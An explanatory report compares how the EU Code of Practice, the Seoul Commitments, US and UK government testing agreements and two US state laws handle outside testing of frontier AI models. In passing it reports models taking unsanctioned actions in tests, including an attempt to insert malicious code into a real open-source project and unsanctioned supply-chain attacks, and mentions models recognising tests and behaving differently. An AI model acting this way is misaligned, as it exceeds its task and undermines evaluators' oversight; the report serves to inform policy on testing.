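# External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice and other frontier AI regimes

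## External evaluation and the five regimes

An external evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards by people outside the company that developed it. The testers may work for a government institute, a nonprofit, a university or a security firm. A capability is something the model can do if a user asks, such as breaking into a computer network. A tendency is something it does unprompted. Safeguards are the measures, inside the model or around it, that stop people from misusing it. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models run all these kinds of tests themselves. Since 2023 governments have also sought a role for outsiders. This has produced five regimes, which differ in legal force and in the companies they cover: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul, the agreements under which US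 and UK government institutes test models, and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran such a test on Claude Mythos Preview, which the US developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute tested how well the model could attack computer systems. One part used capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from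 AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog's summary of the institute's own post.

Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude with much confidence that six successes are a real improvement on three. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

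Other evaluations test what a model tends to do. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Why outsiders test

Anthropic had described Mythos as too powerful for general release. Its own tests would not have settled for a sceptic whether this was a warning or advertising. The law firm Stephenson Harwood concluded that the institute's evaluation confirmed that the company's claims had some substance and supported a position between hype and dismissal.

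The most common argument for outside testing is that companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models. Rumman Chowdhury, the CEO of Humane Intelligence, said at a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Chowdhury also objected that when each company designs its own tests, the results are hard to standardise, share or apply beyond the setting that produced them.

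The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, makes a different case. It argues that third-party assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, add a methodologically independent check and supply expertise that the company lacks. For example, a government institute may have information about weapons that a private company cannot lawfully hold. But the Forum's report recommends such assessments only "where appropriate", and much of the difference between the five regimes is in who decides when an assessment is appropriate.

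Governments also want buyers to trust the products. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK.

An external evaluation is far from a certificate of safety. The UK AI Security Institute says independent evaluations provide a "snapshot". An outside evaluator is also not necessarily independent, since the developer often chooses the evaluator, controls the access and sometimes pays for the work.

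### Levels of access

The access a developer gives an evaluator heavily affects what an evaluation can find. At the lowest level of access, the evaluator queries the public product through the same chat window or API that customers use. Refusals limit what the evaluator can learn this way. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator learns that the safeguard held against one question, but learns little about what the model could explain without that safeguard. A more persistent user might get past the refusal, and someone who stole a copy of the model could train it not to refuse.

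A helpful-only model removes that obstacle. It has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so its answers are closer to the model's full capability. Many developers also run filters outside the model that block suspicious requests, and they must agree separately to switch those off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes tests in which UK AISI gave models internet access and disabled the filters against cyber misuse. The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the task. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. With the filters on, the tests might have missed some of these actions.

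The next level lets the evaluator see more of how a model produced an answer. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the public product often hides some or all of it. An evaluator who can read the hidden reasoning may discover, for instance, that the model had worked out that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Raw output scores are the numbers a model assigns to every possible next word or word fragment before the software picks one. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 will probably look safe in a dozen tries, but the scores can show that it could have given the harmful answer.

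At the deepest level of access, the evaluator works with the model's activations and weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes a prompt, and researchers can sometimes detect in them information that the model's answer leaves out. Weights are the numbers that training produced. An evaluator who holds the weights can retrain the model, for example to measure how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Companies are reluctant to share the weights because they are a developer's most valuable secret, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

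Researchers often describe these types of access as black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses these terms as a scale. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a new model with low systemic risk, while grey-box access might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. Helpful-only models don't fit neatly on this scale, because it measures how much of a model's inner workings an evaluator can see, and an evaluator querying a helpful-only model may see only its answers.

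### The five regimes

**The EU Code.** The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A panel of 13 independent experts drafted it, according to the World Internet Conference (2025), and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers external evaluation and applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above that line. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules have applied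 since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier copy of the list had 28 names. Eight of those, none of them a major model developer, no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta has been added. Most of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk, so the total is a poor guide to how many companies the safety chapter applies to.

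xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported the part of the Code that promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI still has the same external evaluation commitments as Google or OpenAI. Meta declined to sign in 2025, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and was still missing from the September 2026 list of signatories. The AI Act still binds Meta. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance through other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), and it may sign at any time.

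**The Seoul Commitments.** The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Meta, Samsung Electronics, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the large US laboratories (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived in AGORA). Four more joined in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). The commitments have no compute threshold and apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so each company has some discretion in judging whether it is covered. They are voluntary, with no legal force and no end date. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated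 list by the evaluation group METR, includes six Seoul signatories that had not yet published one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai.

The **government testing agreements** grew out of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that access by late April 2024. Later that year, AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The US body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the acronym CAISSI in autumn 2026. The agreements are in operation and remain voluntary in both countries. In June 2026 the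 White House was pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in the US programme (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026). In September it emerged that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026).

**SB 53**, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding state law. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a policy framework. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts this history and a Senate vote of 37 to 0. The bill became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

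**The RAISE Act.** State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. As of 6 December 2026, it is not yet in force and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

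The two state laws use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The provisions that mention outside evaluators apply only to this larger class. A start-up with revenue of $100 million that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer in both states, but it would not have to tell the public about outside testing. The EU would presume that the same model poses systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. The archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives California's Department of Technology until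 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on whether to update these definitions.

The regimes only partly overlap in the companies they cover. Of the 20 Seoul companies, eight had signed the whole EU Code by September 2026 and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The other eleven, including Meta, Nvidia and all three Chinese developers, had signed neither. Some newer arrangements fall outside the five regimes. Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026 six companies, including Meta, signed a White House commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Such audits examine how a company manages risk, while an external evaluation tests the model.

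| Regime | Author | Legal status on 6 December 2026 | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Panel of 13 independent experts; published by the European Commission | Voluntary guide to a binding law; in operation | 21 signatories (September 2026), plus xAI for the safety chapter; that chapter matters only for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Seoul Commitments | Announced by the UK and South Korean governments with the companies | Voluntary; no legal force | 20 companies, including Meta and three Chinese developers |
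| Government testing agreements | CAISI and UK AISI, with individual developers | Voluntary; in operation | Developers that choose to take part, among them OpenAI and Google in the US |
| SB 53 | California legislature | State law; in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act | New York legislature | State law; in force from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |

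## Whether an outside evaluation has to take place

Only the EU Code requires a developer to have outsiders test its model, and the requirement has two exemptions. The Seoul Commitments leave the decision to each company, and the government testing agreements are voluntary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties, but a developer that uses none can comply by reporting that. Earlier versions of both states' legislation would have required audits, but those requirements did not become law.

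### The duty in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a Signatory to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model, in addition to running its own tests (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.5). This duty is part of the full risk assessment that a Signatory must complete before placing a model on the EU market. The duty does not apply to lighter checks during development, such as automated tests at set points in training.

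The duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Every Signatory must assess four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

A Signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and the external evaluation duty extends to any it identifies. One evaluator may cover several risks if it has the expertise, but even a thorough outside test of a model's hacking skills does not meet the duty for biological weapons.

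An adequately qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and appropriate information security, and must agree to protect any confidential business information it needs to see. The Signatory picks the evaluator and judges its qualifications. Anthropic's refusal to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release would therefore not breach the Code in itself, as long as other qualified evaluators tested the model for each risk. Appendix 3.5 does not bind Meta, which has not signed the Code.

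### The exemption for a similarly safe or safer model

A Signatory may skip the outside test for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The exemption spares developers from repeating a full set of tests for every minor variant.

Appendix 2.1 limits which models can serve as the reference. The model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The Signatory must also know the model well, which is assumed for its own models. Finally, it must have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can therefore be a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. By late 2026,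 this probably helps developers of smaller models more than frontier developers, whose newest models are far more capable than any on the market in mid-2025.

To illustrate the comparison, suppose a Signatory called Alder released a model, Alder 4, in February 2026 after a full assessment that included outside evaluators. In September it wants to release Alder 4 Lite, which is smaller and cheaper to run. Alder tests both models on five benchmarks of 200 tasks each.

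| Invented benchmark | Systemic risk | Alder 4 | Alder 4 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tasks | Harmful manipulation | 35% | 35% |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | CBRN | 48% | 63% |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Cyber offence | 62% | 58% |
| Finding software flaws | Cyber offence | 41% | 43% |
| Evading oversight | Loss of control | 22% | 20% |

Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for the exemption:

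1. Alder does not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. Alder may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. Alder knows of no difference between the models, for example in their design, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

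For harmful manipulation, the scores are equal. Alder can skip the outside test if it foresees no new scenario and knows of no relevant difference.

For CBRN risks, the new model solves 126 tasks against 96. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and Alder could hardly call it minor. Alder therefore needs an outside evaluator for this risk even if the new model did worse on every other biology benchmark, because the condition must hold for all the relevant scores.

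Cyber offence is less clear. The puzzle score fell, while the number of tasks solved in the other benchmark rose from 82 to 86. With 200 tasks per model, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no gain or with a gain of more than 10 points. Alder could call the increase negligible and claim the exemption. However, it must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, and a cautious developer would take that as a reason to run more tasks or bring in an evaluator.

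The new model scores slightly lower on loss of control. But suppose Alder plans to sell it as an agent that works unattended for days inside customers' computer systems, which it never offered with Alder 4. If this creates a materially different risk scenario, the exemption doesn't apply, despite the scores. Alder might reply that customers had already built such agents on Alder 4, and benchmark scores can't settle whether the risk scenario is materially different.

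Alder makes all of these decisions itself in the first instance, though it has to justify the exemption to the AI Office. It also chooses the relevant benchmarks and the earlier model to use as the reference, and it may use different reference models for different risks. The choice of benchmark matters because if Alder 4 had already solved 98% of a test, a much more capable successor could gain only two percentage points on it. The benchmarks have to be at least state of the art, which should exclude a nearly solved test, but Alder also decides whether a benchmark meets that standard.

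The Code's wording probably prevents a developer from chaining exemptions, for example by using Alder 4 Lite as the reference for its next model. With such a chain, a series of minor gains might take the company a long way from the last model that outsiders had tested. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped the outside tests arguably has not. Samwald and colleagues refer to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which supports this stricter reading, but they do not expressly forbid a chain. If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the Signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the parts it skipped.

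### The exemption for a failed search

A Signatory may also go without an outside test if it searches early for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The Signatory must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies.

A Signatory that cannot find an outside evaluator can still release the model, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. In principle this should make approval harder, because the Code already requires a safety margin in that decision. But the Code sets no minimum for the extra margin, so a developer confident in its own tests might add very little.

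Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and several developers may want the same one in the same month. Without the exemption, the launch dates of a Signatory that released models often could depend on when an outside evaluator was available.

Appendix 3.5 also leaves an opening for a developer that would prefer not to find an evaluator. It does not specify how early an early search must start, what fee is reasonable, or what happens if an evaluator turns the work down because the terms are poor. However, a Signatory must offer outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, so a call for applications that offered none of these would be hard to defend as a genuine search. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that ran a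 token search each time would have a weak case, but the AI Office would have to notice and object.

Small and medium-sized Signatories may ask the AI Office for support or resources to help them meet the duty.

### What counts as independent

Samwald and colleagues define an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the Signatory's control, including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

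The definition appears to allow a developer to pay its evaluator. It excludes dependence, but an organisation can accept a fee without depending on it. The mention of contractual safeguards also makes most sense if the developer and evaluator have a contract. Appendix 3.5 requires Signatories to provide adequate budgets for computing and engineering, which would be difficult to reconcile with a ban on all financial support.

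The definition gives no percentage of income above which payment creates dependence, so the limit is unclear. A security firm that earned 2% of its revenue from one developer would probably meet the definition, while a nonprofit that earned 60% of its income from the same developer probably would not. The definition also does not mention repeat business, although an evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason to be lenient with this one, even if the current fee is small. Signatories have agreed to read the chapter together with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the Office could set a clearer limit.

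On the most natural reading of the Code, a test by a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or CAISI would satisfy the duty, but only for the risks the institute tested and only if the work met the Code's standards for rigour. UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview using simulated network attacks, for example, could help to meet the duty for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation. The Code neither names government institutes as eligible evaluators nor excludes them. It requires a Signatory to describe how input from governments influences its decisions, "other than as the result of independent external evaluations". That wording allows for a government evaluator but does not settle the point. UK AISI describes evaluations by state bodies as independent, and a government institute does not rely on developers for its budget or management.

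The EU Code's definition covers only ties to the developer. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US institute were reporting informally to a White House office. This would not disqualify the institute under the Code, although it may affect how much other governments trust its findings.

Some outside work also falls short of the duty because it doesn't include an evaluation of the model. OpenAI groups its work with third parties into independent evaluations of risks such as cybersecurity and scheming, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field. The independent evaluations are the clearest fit for Appendix 3.5. A review of methods does not test the model, and an expert session would count only if it were rigorous enough to qualify as a model evaluation.

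### The Seoul wording and the state laws

The Seoul Commitments require much less. Under commitment I, in the copy archived by AGORA, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". These results could come from, for example, independent third parties, the companies' home governments or other bodies those governments consider appropriate.

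The sentence is about considering results, and a company that has commissioned no outside evaluation may have none to consider. The words "as appropriate" also let the company decide whether any existing results matter. In another commitment, companies explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments "if at all", so the text allows companies to involve no outsiders.

In a separate, firmer passage, the Seoul companies affirm that they will implement current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. In red-teaming, testers attack a model as an adversary would. The passage omits the qualifier "as appropriate", so a company that never let outsiders attack any of its frontier models would struggle to claim it had kept the promise. But the passage does not specify how often red-teaming should happen or how independent the testers must be,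 so a few days' work by a contractor might be enough.

In the invented example, the Seoul Commitments would allow Alder to release its new model without an outside CBRN test, despite the rise from 48% to 63%, if Alder considered its own tests sufficient. SB 53 would also allow this, though if Alder were a large frontier developer, it would have to disclose the extent of third-party involvement and could lawfully report none. The RAISE Act will have the same effect once it is in force.

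### The audits that fell away

Legislators in both states had considered going further. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to assess the risks of their models and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes part of the veto message, in which Newsom accepted the need for safety protocols and enforceable consequences but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He does not object to audits in particular in the quoted passage.

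Compulsory audits returned in July 2025, when the committee proposed amendments to SB 53. From 2030, large developers would have needed a third-party audit every year. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended third-party assessments, and the committee presented the audit as a way to carry out that recommendation. It chose 2030 to give what it called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The amendments would also have applied the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, a fifth of the threshold in the final law. The version Newsom signed in September did not include the audit requirement.

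That requirement differed from the EU duty. The auditor would have checked whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol, and the bill set no particular standard for what a protocol had to contain. A company whose protocol provided for no outside testing could have passed every audit without an outsider ever running the model. But an auditor would have been well placed to catch a company that skipped outside tests it had chosen to promise in its protocol, and California lost that check.

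New York's bill changed in a similar way. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final Act omits a third-party audit requirement that appeared in the initial proposal and in earlier drafts. Law firms' accounts differ on whether the version that lawmakers approved in June 2025 still contained it, so it is unclear whether the legislature dropped the audit before that vote or it was removed later in negotiations with Governor Hochul.

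### How the EU duty was drafted

The EU duty also met resistance. The second draft of the Code came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, with around 1,000 stakeholders involved in the process (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). After the third draft came out, the think tank interface wrote that mandatory third-party assessment before a company deploys a model had "arguably proven the most contentious" of all the measures, and described mounting opposition from industry.

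According to interface, such an assessment consists of an independent review of the provider's risk management and a series of tests on the model. The final Code requires outside tests, subject to the exemptions, but calls for outside assurance of a company's risk management only "as appropriate". The July 2025 version of SB 53 was nearly the reverse, as it would have required an outside review of the company's conduct but no outside test of its models.

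The safety section of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. None of the ten is specifically about external evaluation. The external evaluation duty is in an appendix, which has the same force for Signatories as a commitment because Measure 3.2 requires them to evaluate their models as the appendix specifies.

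The third draft also contained no key performance indicators (numerical measures of whether a company is complying) and warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. Instead, it sharpened the reporting commitments. This helps to explain why so much now depends on undefined terms such as "minor increases" and "early search efforts". A developer has considerable freedom in applying these terms, and the main check is that it has to explain its decisions to the AI Office.

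### The case for and against compulsion

The main argument for making outside evaluation compulsory is that developers can opt out of a voluntary one when they have the most reason to avoid it, such as when a model is worrying or a launch date is tight. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 shows that even a company that has previously cooperated with an institute can refuse access to a particular model. A requirement also keeps careful companies from being disadvantaged by costs and delays that their competitors avoid.

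interface argued that external assessments are essential to protecting European citizens and can strengthen European AI innovation. It drew a comparison with syringes and boilers. The analogy has some force, since buyers of those products cannot easily check their safety for themselves either. But inspectors of boilers know what a safe boiler looks like. Evaluators of frontier models are still working out what to measure, and a model can pass today's tests and still behave badly in a setting that nobody thought to try.

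Several of the objections stem from that immaturity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises critics as arguing that the evidence of risk is still too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. The committee responded by citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chaired the drafting of the EU Code. The report warns that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Outside tests produce some of the missing evidence, so this dilemma seems a weaker argument against requiring them than against requiring, say, a particular safeguard.

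The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them, because a company's own teams know its systems best. This is a sound reason to keep internal testing, and it is compatible with the EU duty, which applies in addition to internal tests.

A more practical objection is that there are too few qualified evaluators, so a mandate that took effect too soon would produce delays or poor work. This is mainly an argument about timing. The California amendment addressed it by delaying the mandate until 2030, and the EU Code addresses it by exempting Signatories that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. Deep access also carries a security risk, which Signatories are to take into account under the Code when they grant it.

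The most serious objection is that a mandate without standards may achieve very little. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, warns that an evaluator might agree to a narrow scope, test only that, and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also warns that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers. Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the objection does not depend on Desai's authority. If a law requires an outside report but sets no standard for its quality, developers have good reason to choose an undemanding evaluator. Unlike a bare requirement to hire an auditor, the EU Code partly meets this objection, because it sets qualification criteria and defines independence.

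### The White House accord

The US got a voluntary version of such a requirement on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of controls:

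1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

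The accord is a bigger step for Meta and Nvidia than for the others. Neither has signed the EU Code, so until September their main public commitment on outside testing was the Seoul text. The accord calls for an outside assessment without the qualifier "as appropriate". But the assessment covers whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company may choose an auditor rather than an evaluator. An auditor could examine logs, procedures and staffing without ever testing the model. Desai also points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

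The accord originally had no deadlines. After a 3 December meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

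Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for completing an audit. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything. The dates also fall in an awkward order, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for putting in place minimum internal standards for the controls those auditors will check.

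## How the US and UK government testing agreements work

The US and UK government institutes can test frontier models before release only if the developer agrees. Under these agreements, the developer gives the institute's staff access to new models. The staff test the models, report their findings to the developer and inform other parts of government. The developer decides what to change and when to release the model, and neither institute can block the release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second US channel, led by security agencies, for testing how well models can hack.

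### The US agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes had agreed earlier that year to develop tests together and exchange information and staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the companies'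 memoranda as not legally binding.

The programme continued after the change of administration in 2025, but its emphasis shifted. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST did not list the changes. In 2024 NIST had emphasised safety risks and ways to reduce them, whereas the 2026 announcement stressed national security and "the state of international AI competition".

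Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a government weapons specialist could, for example, check a model's answers against secret information that the developer is not allowed to see.

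By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many took place before release or how thorough they were, so the total could include anything from two-day checks to two-month studies.

The developer and the participating agencies learn the results, but the public learns only what CAISI or the developer chooses to publish. CAISI has published much less since June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's new order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside government.

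The text of the agreements does not appear to be public either, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer has to offer every major model, whether CAISI may publish a finding without the developer's consent, or how either side can withdraw.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, he had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to others. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order allows up to 30.

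LaCasse cites a Politico report that the administration was split into three camps over how far to go. Sacks favoured innovation with few restrictions, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Claude Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look, which is largely what the order provides.

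The process has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the score or other threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
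3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government early access, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model before its wider release.

Everything the developer does in this process is voluntary. A clause in the order also bars officials from interpreting it as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to the interpretation of one section of the order, and it does not prevent Congress from creating a licence or the administration from using its existing powers.

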